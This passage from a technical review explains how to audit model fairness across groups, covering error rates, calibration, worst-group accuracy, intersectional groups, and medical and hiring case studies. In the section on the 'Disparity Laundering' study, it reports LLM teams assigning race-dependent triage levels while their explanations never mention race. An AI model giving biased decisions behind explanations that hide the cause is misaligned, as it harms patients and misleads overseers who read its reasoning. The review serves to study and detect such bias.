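The model is right about 320 of the 400 majority patients and 80 of the 100 minority patients, so its accuracy is 0.80 in both groups. Even the within-group kappas are equal. But most errors in the majority are false alarms, and most errors in the minority are missed illnesses. An analyst can find this by calculating the error rates within each group:

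- false negative rate = ill people predicted healthy / all ill people = 1 − sensitivity
- false positive rate = healthy people predicted ill / all healthy people = 1 − specificity

| Measure | Majority | Minority | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | More errors of any kind |
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.53 | Labels that barely distinguish the group's members |
| Sensitivity | 0.92 | 0.57 | Missed illness, if low |
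| False negative rate | 0.08 | 0.43 | Missed illness, if high |
| Specificity | 0.57 | 0.92 | False alarms, if low |
| False positive rate | 0.43 | 0.08 | False alarms, if high |

Auditors often reduce two groups' rates to a gap or a ratio. Here the gap in false negative rates is 35 percentage points, and the minority's rate is 5.6 times the majority's. Gaps and ratios can rank models differently. In Gender Shades, IBM's error rates for darker and lighter faces were 22.4% and 3.2%, a gap of 19.2 points and a ratio of 7. Microsoft's were 12.9% and 0.7%, a gap of 12.2 points and a ratio of 18. IBM had the larger disparity by gap and Microsoft by ratio, so auditors should publish the rates themselves.

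*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) defines "equalized odds" as equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates across all groups, and "equal opportunity" as equal sensitivity alone. "Demographic parity" requires the model to make positive predictions for the same share of each group, whether or not they are correct. The example fails all three conditions because the model predicts illness for 75% of the majority and 25% of the minority.

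### Worst-group accuracy

With many groups, a table of rates is hard to compare between models, so machine learning researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study models that rely on misleading shortcuts.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can often guess the bird from the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are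 common in the contradictions, which gives the model another shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error, with a method that minimises the error of the worst-performing group. The new method helped little on two of the datasets when the networks could fit their training examples almost perfectly, because no group then had much training error left to reduce. It worked once the researchers stopped training early.

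| Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training, stopped early: average | Worst-group training, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

A model with an average accuracy of 94.8% misclassified more than half of the photographs in one group. Correcting most of these errors lowered average accuracy by three percentage points.

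Worst-group accuracy depends on how the analyst defines the groups. In the 500-patient example, it is 0.80 if the groups are the majority and the minority, so it indicates no problem. Sagawa and colleagues also divided people or images by their correct label. That would split the patients into four groups, and accuracy would be only 0.57 for ill minority patients and for healthy majority patients.

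Worst-group accuracy also depends on the test data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority groups, for example their mix of bird species. One method that had scored slightly better than its rivals on the original Waterbirds data then lost about 34.7% of its worst-group performance.

### Subgroup AUC and its cross-group variants

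Error rates also depend on the threshold at which a score counts as a positive prediction. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means the model ranks every positive case above every negative one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

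A single AUC can hide differences between groups just as accuracy can. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed three versions for each group, where "background" means everyone outside it:

- Subgroup AUC compares the group's positive cases with its own negative cases. A low value means that the model can't tell the group's members apart.
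- Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC compares positive cases from the background with negative cases from the group. A low value means that the group's negative cases score too high, which leads to false positives.
- Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC compares negative cases from the background with positive cases from the group. A low value means that the group's positive cases score too low, which leads to false negatives.

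For the minority patients in the example, subgroup AUC is 0.75, the same as for the majority. BPSN AUC is 0.92, but BNSP AUC is only 0.57, so ill minority patients rank only slightly higher, on average, than healthy majority patients. If a hospital ordered a single waiting list by score, many ill minority patients would wait behind healthy majority patients.

Borkan and colleagues of Google's Jigsaw unit applied the measures to Perspective, Jigsaw's software for detecting rude or disrespectful online comments. They used 77,000 simple sentences, half of them toxic, that mentioned various identities. For sentences containing the word "homosexual", subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the software nearly always ranked toxic sentences above harmless ones. But BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with that word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. A website that removed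 comments above a fixed score would therefore have deleted many harmless ones. In a later version, BPSN AUC for the word was 0.91.

These measures suit groups with different prevalence because each compares a positive case with a negative case, regardless of how many there are of each. In a separate set of 1.8 million real comments, people labelled 8% of all comments as toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned gay people.

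AUC can still be high when a group's scores shift, if the shift leaves the order of positive and negative cases intact. For sentences with the word "bisexual", BPSN AUC was 0.97, yet the harmless ones scored well above harmless background sentences. Borkan and colleagues therefore added a measure of how far a group's scores are shifted relative to other cases with the same label. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, where 0 means no average shift, and was 0.35 for the harmless sentences with "bisexual".

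### The health-cost algorithm and calibration

Another check is whether a score means the same thing in each group. A model is calibrated within groups if, in every group, the share of people at each score who have the outcome equals that score. The model in the example passes this test because, in both groups, 80% of the patients who score 0.8 are ill, as are 20% of those who score 0.2.

Calibration was central to the best-known audit of a medical algorithm, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses, using scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra-care programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

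The software predicted medical costs about equally well for both races, but its scores were not calibrated for illness. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs in the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score.

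The difference arose because hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicted spending accurately therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, even though it did not use race as an input. To find out how much the choice of outcome mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

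| Outcome predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models looked fairly similar by overall measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first and the last. The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried an outcome that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores by 84%.

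The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% came from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) wrongly describes the increase as the effect of predicting need instead of cost. The model that researchers trained to predict chronic conditions reached 26.7%, so changing the predicted outcome may help much less than the simulated replacement did.

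In 2024, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examined the case to ask which patient characteristics such a model should use. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for spotting a biased outcome before developers build a full model. The test used data on 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

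The model in the example is calibrated, but it misses 43% of illness in the minority and 8% in the majority. This isn't a quirk of the numbers. In any group, the false positive rate depends on prevalence, sensitivity and the positive predictive value (how often a positive prediction is right):

false positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − positive predictive value) / positive predictive value × sensitivity

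Sensitivity and prevalence determine the number of true positives, and the positive predictive value then determines the number of false positives. Dividing the false positives by the number of healthy people gives the formula for the false positive rate. For the majority, the rate is 0.65 / 0.35 × 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.43, and for the minority it is 0.35 / 0.65 × 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.57 = 0.08.

If positive predictive value is 0.80 in both groups and sensitivity is also equal, the majority's false positive rate must be 3.4 times the minority's, because illness is more common in the majority. A model's predictions can be equally reliable in both groups and have equal error rates only if prevalence is the same or the model makes no mistakes.

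This result settled part of a public dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica accused its developer, Northpointe, of racial discrimination because the score's error rates differed by race. Northpointe replied that its scores were calibrated. Both claims could be true, and independent proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova showed that the company could not generally have satisfied both standards.

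Developers can trade one standard for the other, but doing so can add false alarms. Suppose the hospital in the example wants minority patients to have the same sensitivity as the majority, 0.92. The remaining minority patients all have the same score, so the hospital would have to flag about 82% of them at random. That would find 12 more ill people and add 49 false alarms. Only 37% of positive predictions would then be correct in the minority, compared with 80% in the majority.

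Which standard matters more depends on the decision. If a missed illness is far worse than an unnecessary test, unequal sensitivity is a serious problem. If doctors act on the score, they also need a given score to mean the same risk for every patient. But calibration alone guarantees very little. If 65% of majority patients and 35% of minority patients were ill, a model that gave every majority patient a score of 0.65 and every minority patient 0.35 would be calibrated within both groups, but it couldn't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones in either group.

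### Underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, examined models that predict diagnoses from X-rays. Developers usually reported performance only for all patients together, and by that standard these models were among the best available. Their average AUCs were 0.834, 0.805 and 0.835 on three large American datasets, and 0.859 on the three combined (707,626 images).

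Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues then measured how often a model wrongly gave an ill patient the label "no finding", which means that it detected no disease:

underdiagnosis rate = ill patients labelled "no finding" / all ill patients

In the dataset with the most information about patients, from a Boston hospital, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The results by sex and age were similar in the second dataset and in the combined one. In the third, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but only 37 of its test images labelled "no finding" came from people over 80.

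The groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that the models were selectively labelling these patients healthy rather than just being noisier for them, since noise would have increased both kinds of error.

Differences in prevalence probably explain part of this pattern. Patients under 20 were far less likely to be ill, and the researchers used one threshold for everyone. As in the example, a calibrated model with one threshold can miss more of the illness in a group where illness is less common. The researchers also calculated how often patients labelled "no finding" were in fact ill. This rate was lower for younger patients than for older ones, and lower for women than for men. But having more healthy patients in a group can lower this rate without helping those who are ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosis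 rates should be equal even when prevalence is not, which is reasonable if hospitals use the models to decide whom a doctor sees first.

Separate thresholds for each group could equalise the underdiagnosis rates. But the hospital would need to know each patient's group, estimates for small groups would be unreliable, and false alarm rates might differ much more between groups. Equalising both error rates could require deliberately making the model worse for some patients.

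### Medical audits in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have not removed these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a 2025 audit of models that learn from both images and text, found that underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so chance is an unlikely explanation. As in 2021, groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have fewer false alarms.

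Many developers still don't look for such gaps. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of 84 studies of software that supports surgical decisions. Only five (6%) reported any analysis of equity between patients.

Sometimes hospitals have lacked even a reliable overall figure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was 0.63 and its sensitivity 33%. Doctors had not noticed its poor performance because they see alerts for one patient at a time. They would find it even harder to detect a failure confined to one group of patients.

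### Legal duties to report results by group

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of these:

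impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio. Under a separate guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, no group's selection rate should be below 80% of the highest (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, *The long road to fairer algorithms*).

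If the model in the example selected people for jobs, the minority's impact ratio would be 25% / 75% = 0.33. The ratio doesn't use reference labels, so it detects unequal selection but not unequal errors. A tool that chose candidates at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and medicine, to document accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom they intend the system to be used. Instructions for users must also cover performance for these groups where appropriate. The act doesn't prescribe a particular measure or a maximum gap between groups.

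These duties were to apply from August 2026, but Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the EU has postponed them while it completes standards and guidance. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Ragnedda and Ruiu also warn that an auditor may approve an unfair system if the audit begins only after an institution has decided what the model should predict. An auditor who had compared the health-cost software's predictions with actual costs, separately for Black and white patients, would have found almost no difference. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to record who chose the outcome and what alternatives those people considered.

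## Small, overlapping and unnamed groups, 2018 to 2026

Gender Shades found the highest error rates only after Buolamwini and Gebru combined skin type with gender. Dividing people more finely can uncover failures that broader groups hide, but every figure becomes less certain because each group has fewer people. Some failures affect groups that nobody has recorded.

### Small samples

Suppose a model labels 36 of a group's 40 members correctly. Its sample accuracy is 0.90, but the Wilson 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.96. Kappa within the group is even less certain. If the two labels are equally common, kappa is 0.80, and Bland's formula gives an interval from about 0.61 to 0.99.

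A power calculation estimates how likely a statistical test is to detect a difference of a given size. If a model's true accuracy is 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another, a standard test with 40 people from each will detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, the usual target, takes about 200 people per group. Detecting a gap between 0.90 and 0.85 that often takes nearly 700 per group. Comparing sensitivity requires even larger samples, because only ill people count towards it. At a prevalence of 5%, a hospital would have to test about 4,000 members of a group to include 200 who are ill.

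Combining attributes leaves few people in each group. Five attributes with three values each make 243 groups, so a test set of 10,000 people would average only 41 per group. Real groups also vary in size. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), Herlihy, Truong and colleagues divided 5,000 American diabetes patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender. The sample included 620 women over 80, but only six of them were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 groups had fewer than ten patients. Analysts often leave such groups out or merge them into "other", which can hide a failure in any one of them.

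Many analysts use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for a group's accuracy. They draw many new samples from the group's data, with replacement, recalculate the accuracy each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This method can fail in a very small group. If a model is right about all six members, it is right about everyone in every resample, so the interval runs from 1 to 1, whereas Wilson's method gives 0.61 to 1. Herlihy and colleagues found that intervals bootstrapped separately within each group missed the true value much too often. The intervals were far more reliable when they estimated the random variation from all groups together.

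A dataset can also contain less evidence than its number of records suggests. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed tests of five companies' speech recognition systems, which had made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. The data contained 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. An analysis that treated every recording as independent found that particular combinations of race and gender mattered beyond the separate effects of each. When the researchers first averaged each speaker's recordings, they still found the separate effects but no longer had good evidence for the combined effect.

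### Chance gaps between groups

Worst-group accuracy is especially sensitive to chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.90 in each of ten groups, and an analyst tests 40 people from each. On average, the worst group in the sample will have an accuracy of 0.822 and the best 0.966, a gap of about 14 percentage points that is due entirely to chance.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups and the variance across all of them. In their simulations, every one overstated the true differences. For the variance, they could calculate by how much:

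expected variance of observed accuracies = variance of true accuracies + average sampling variance

In the example, the true accuracies don't vary, and each group's sampling variance is 0.9 × 0.1 / 40 = 0.00225, so the observed accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 0.047 by chance alone. This sampling noise can also distort comparisons between attributes. A model's accuracy may appear more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age groups because each language group contains fewer people.

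An analyst can correct the variance between groups by subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance. Bootstrapping requires a second subtraction, because resampling adds another round of random variation. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups with equal true accuracy. None of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of 0 when uncorrected or corrected once, but more than 99% did when corrected twice. When they applied the methods to a model that predicted income from census records, the uncorrected intervals indicated that sensitivity differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the doubly corrected intervals included 0 in both cases.

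An interval that includes 0 doesn't prove that groups are treated equally. Herlihy and colleagues found no statistically detectable variation in false negative rates among their 32 groups of diabetes patients, but concluded that the sample was too small to determine whether the rates differed.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Analysts can often improve an estimate for a small group by using results from other groups. A simple method, empirical Bayes, moves each group's accuracy towards the average:

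adjusted accuracy = average accuracy + weight × (group accuracy − average accuracy)

weight = variance of true accuracies / (variance of true accuracies + group's sampling variance)

Suppose the average accuracy is 0.90 and the groups' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.05. If a model gets 80% of a group of 40 right, the weight on the group's own result is 0.53 and its adjusted accuracy is about 0.85. For a group of 400 with the same result, the weight is 0.92 and the adjusted accuracy is 0.81, because the larger sample is better evidence that the group differs from the average.

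Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, borrow mainly from similar groups. Results for Black men aged 39 to 52, for example, can draw on those for younger Black men and for white men of the same age. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a second statistical model, called an evaluation model, to everyone's data. It describes how the original model's scores depend on a person's true label, group and other characteristics.
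2. Check it on data it has not seen. If it describes a group's scores worse than a curve fitted to that group alone, revise it or return to the ordinary estimate.
3. Use it to simulate many scores for each group, and calculate error rates or AUC from them.
4. Repeat the process on bootstrap samples to obtain confidence intervals.

Miller and colleagues tested this method on a model that predicted hospital readmissions. They treated the model's results on 96,229 admissions as the truth and estimated them from samples of 5,000. The method improved on ordinary estimates most in the smallest groups, but its intervals were slightly too narrow. In a separate simulation of heart disease risk, an evaluation model that left out important interactions between attributes was less accurate than the ordinary method.

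Herlihy and colleagues model the performance figure directly, as a baseline plus contributions from race, age, gender and each combination of them. A penalty keeps these contributions near zero unless the data support them. In groups of 25 or fewer, the method was much more accurate than the ordinary estimate, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower without missing the true value more often. Plain empirical Bayes was about as accurate, so analysts who need only a point estimate may not need the more complicated method.

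Borrowing information from other groups can hide a real failure in a very small group that is unlike them. If the model was wrong about four people in a group of ten, empirical Bayes, with the same average and spread as before, would raise the group's estimated accuracy from 0.60 to about 0.83. That may be the best guess on average, but someone responsible for the group should also know about the four errors.

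### Fairness gerrymandering

A model can treat every race equally and every gender equally but still treat combinations of the two very differently. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a model that selects all the Black men and white women, and nobody else, from a population divided evenly by race and gender.

| Share selected | Men | Women | All |
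|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model's results can be equal across groups defined by a single attribute, but unequal across groups defined by a combination of attributes. This is called fairness gerrymandering, although it can happen unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, cites experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making models fairer often produced this pattern.

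An auditor can't demand equal results for every possible group, because the people whom a model misclassified are themselves a group. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can define from protected attributes such as race and gender. There may still be too many groups to check one at a time, so the researchers turn the audit into a prediction problem. To look for unequal false positive rates, the auditor takes everyone whose correct label is negative and trains a second model to predict, from protected attributes alone, which of them the first model labelled positive. Any pattern the second model finds describes a group with an unusual false positive rate.

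Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, no efficient method is guaranteed to find every such group. In practice, ordinary learning methods often succeed. Kearns and colleagues tested the approach on data about crime in 1,994 American communities, with 18 protected attributes mostly related to race. One algorithm repeatedly adjusted the model while another searched for the group it treated worst. The resulting models had roughly equal false positive rates across the groups considered and still made useful predictions.

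However, their definition of fairness gives small groups little protection. For selection rates, it requires:

group's share of the population × difference between the group's rate and the overall rate ≤ a chosen limit

If the limit is 0.01, the selection rate for half the population can differ from the overall rate by only two percentage points. For 2% of the population it can differ by 50 points, and for 1% by any amount. Kearns and colleagues have a sound statistical reason for weighting groups by size, because estimates for small groups are unreliable. But a model that fails a small minority completely can still satisfy the definition, just as it can still have a high pooled kappa.

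### Multicalibration

In 2017, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, extended calibration to overlapping groups. Calibration within a few large groups guarantees little, as the previous section explained. Multicalibration requires calibration within every sufficiently large group in a much bigger collection, such as all the groups that some combination of four attributes can define. An algorithm can work towards this in three steps:

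1. Find a group and a score for which the share of people with the outcome differs from the score by more than a chosen tolerance.
2. Move those people's scores to remove the difference.
3. Repeat until it finds no more such differences.

In the previous section's example, 75 minority patients had a risk score of 0.2, and 15 of them were ill. Suppose 25 of the 75 are women over 60, and that 11 of these women and four of the other 50 patients are ill. A multicalibrated model would give the women a score of 0.44 and the others 0.08. If the hospital flagged everyone who scored above 0.4, sensitivity in the minority would rise from 0.57 to 0.89, but this would add 14 false alarms. Flagging patients at random to reach a similar sensitivity added 49 false alarms.

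This improvement is possible only if the data contain something that distinguishes the patients at higher risk. Unlike many fairness requirements, multicalibration need not reduce overall accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a developer can adjust any model to satisfy it without increasing the model's squared error.

The method still needs enough people in each group. In the simplest version of the analysis, halving the size of the smallest protected group multiplies the sample needed for the guarantee by 64. The paper also gives a lower figure, but six Hispanic women over 80 are still too few to calibrate any score reliably.

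### Hidden stratification and slice discovery

Some groups are missing from an audit because the data contain no label for them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied this problem, called hidden stratification, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). The label "lung cancer", for example, covers both solid tumours and less dense, subsolid ones, which look different on a scan. If subsolid tumours are rare in the test set, a model can miss many of them and still have high overall sensitivity.

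Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They used three techniques:

- Schema completion means adding more detailed labels to the test cases, such as the type of tumour.
- Error auditing means looking through a model's mistakes for features they have in common.
- Algorithmic measurement means letting a program group similar cases and comparing the model's performance between the groups.

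Experts can find only the subsets they think to label or the error patterns they notice. Later researchers therefore concentrated on slice discovery, the automatic search for slices, which are subsets of cases with something in common. One such method, *Domino* (2022), uses a separate model trained on both images and text to represent each case as a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. It then groups cases that resemble each other in content, correct label and prediction, and suggests words to describe what each group shares.

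Domino's developers tested it in 1,235 settings where they already knew which slice the model failed on. It correctly identified 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed nearly two thirds of the known failures, a Domino search that finds nothing can't establish that a model has no failing slices. Slices on which the model performed only slightly worse remained especially hard to find.

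Many searches group cases by the tested model's internal representation. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how a machine took an X-ray. If that variation still causes errors, the affected images may not form a separate group in the network's representation. Domino uses a separate model, so it depends less on what the tested network has learned to ignore.

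Better records would help, but developers may not know in advance what to record. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures in medical imaging don't always match the information developers have about patients. Most methods that train a model to perform better on its worst group, including Sagawa and colleagues' method, assume the groups are known.

Analysts sometimes know which groups matter but have no record of who belongs to them, so they estimate each person's probability of membership. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that analysts cannot use the observed data alone to bound the resulting error in a measured disparity. They also need assumptions about how the errors in group membership arise.

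### Differences in cases and labels

Even a gap too large to be chance may not come from a fault in the model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that the best possible model, trained on unlimited and representative data, would usually still perform differently across groups. One reason is that some groups have more hard-to-predict cases. A difference in the mix of cases can create a gap or conceal one, as in these invented figures.

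| Example and group | Share of clear cases | Accuracy, clear cases | Accuracy, unclear cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap created: group A | 80% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Gap created: group B | 40% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Gap concealed: group A | 60% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gap concealed: group B | 80% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a comparison that gives both groups the same mix of cases. In the first example, weighting group A's cases to match group B's lowers A's accuracy to 0.80, and the gap disappears. In the second, it raises A's accuracy to 0.90, and a gap of five percentage points appears. When they applied this kind of adjustment to American census data, differences in recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for a model that predicted income than for one that predicted enrolment in public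 health insurance.

The right adjustment depends on why the groups differ, which may not be clear from the data. Matching people on their characteristics fully explains a gap only if people with the same characteristics have the same risk in every group. An adjusted comparison can also make a poor model look acceptable. Suppose group B has most of the unclear cases, but the developers collected little data from it. The model may be equally bad at unclear cases in both groups, so the adjusted gap is zero, even though more data from group B would have improved the model and helped that group most. Pfohl and colleagues therefore advise analysts to report both adjusted and unadjusted results.

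Even a calibrated model's error rates can differ between groups simply because prevalence differs. Poor reference labels can also create a gap. If a model is right about 95% of people in each of two groups, but one in ten reference labels in one group is wrong at random, its measured accuracy in that group will be 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. Labels can also hide a gap if they share the model's bias, as medical costs did in the software that Obermeyer and colleagues audited. If a hospital has diagnoses only for patients whom doctors chose to test, the ordinary and adjusted comparisons may not hold for its patients as a whole. An analyst would need to know how doctors chose whom to test.

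Group results are still useful despite these problems. Pfohl and colleagues assume throughout that the goal is accurate prediction for every group. A measured gap is a good reason to investigate, though it is weak evidence of the cause.

### Paired cases and *Disparity Laundering*

One way to remove differences in case mix is to show a model the same case twice with one detail changed. Research on human emergency department staff shows why this is needed. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) describes observational studies in which Black and Hispanic patients received less urgent triage scores than white patients with the same complaints. Unequal access to healthcare could also have affected how ill the patients were on arrival, so the gap alone did not establish that staff had judged equally ill patients differently.

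*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026) applied paired tests to teams of AI models. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 120 real emergency visits and changed only the patient's stated race, for example from "47-year-old White male" to "47-year-old Black male". Each team had five copies of one language model. The copies first chose a triage level independently, from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then revised it over two rounds after reading some of the others' answers. A final step combined their decisions. The researchers tested five models with four arrangements of who could read whose answers, making 20 teams, and ran each team three times.

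All 20 teams gave the Black versions more urgent triage on average. The gaps were small, about 0.02 to 0.07 triage levels. One team, built from the model Qwen3, gave both versions the same level in 331 of 360 pairs, or 92%. In the other 29 pairs, the Black version received the more urgent level 23 times and the white version six times. The agreement rate does not measure this imbalance.

Reporting accuracy by group would not have revealed the problem either. In the 60 cases where the teams' decisions could be compared with the triage levels in the hospital's records, the average error for the Black and white versions differed by at most 0.044 levels in any team. Each decision also looked plausible on its own. Wang and colleagues call this disparity laundering, because a bias in the individual models reappears as a seemingly neutral consensus.

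Wang and colleagues tried two simple corrections at the final step, where a model combined the earlier decisions. They told that model to ignore race and, separately, removed race from the description it received. Neither change moved a gap by more than about 0.02 levels, because the earlier decisions already contained the bias. Warning every model in the team about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. When the models explained their choices in a separate run, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race, so reading their reasoning would not have revealed the bias.

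The researchers' preferred remedy gives each of the five copies a different version of the patient: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no stated race. When every copy could read all the others' answers, the gap between the copies that saw the Black and white versions shrank by 67% to 94%. When each copy could read only the one before it, the gap grew in three of the five models. Removing race from every copy's description worked at least as well in this experiment, because it guaranteed identical decisions for both versions with almost no change in accuracy.

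The direction of the bias is the paper's strongest finding. The gap favoured the Black version in 57 of the 60 runs and was zero in the other three, although all 20 teams judged the same 120 cases and so aren't 20 independent confirmations. The evidence that every model had an arrangement that amplified its bias is much weaker. For the Qwen3 team above, the gap grew from 0.044 to 0.047 levels, equivalent to about one triage level in one of its 360 pairs. Another team was counted as amplifying its bias although its gap did not change. Wang and colleagues report only descriptive estimates and don't test whether such small changes could be due to chance.

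A test that changes one word also measures only that word's effect. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, studied bias that enters through other details in a patient's record. Such bias may remain after a hospital removes race. AI systems that call on other software have further possible sources of bias. Xu, Jin and Li (2026), in *DUCX*, divide the disparities of such systems for chest X-rays into those that arise from the tools they use, the order in which they use them, and the model's reasoning.

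Paired tests can't replace group-by-group results on real cases. A model that ignored race would pass every paired test of this kind, but could still miss illness more often in one group if that group's symptoms differed from those it had learned to recognise.

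## Labels from human annotators and AI models, 2021 to 2026

The previous sections mostly compared groups of people whom a model judged, such as patients or test takers, but the annotators who supply the reference labels belong to groups too. They may disagree on questions of judgement, such as whether a post is offensive, and developers usually combine their answers into one label before training or scoring a model. This can erase a group's view, and comparing the model with the combined labels cannot recover it.

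### Majority-vote labels

Developers typically have three to five human annotators label each item, then keep the most common answer. This deals well with careless mistakes. If each of five annotators is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time.

Majority voting works less well when annotators disagree because they see an item differently. Suppose a fifth of all annotators belong to a group that certain posts insult, and everyone in the group finds these posts offensive but nobody else does. If a developer randomly assigns five annotators to each post, the group will have a majority on only about 6% of the posts. With 25 annotators per post, it will have a majority on fewer than one in 1,000, so collecting more labels makes the vote more likely to label these posts inoffensive.

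A model can then get a higher kappa by leaving out the minority's objections. Suppose the same five people label 1,000 posts, and four of them always agree, calling 200 offensive. The fifth, who belongs to the insulted group, calls those 200 and another 100 offensive. The majority label marks only the 200 as offensive. This table compares three models.

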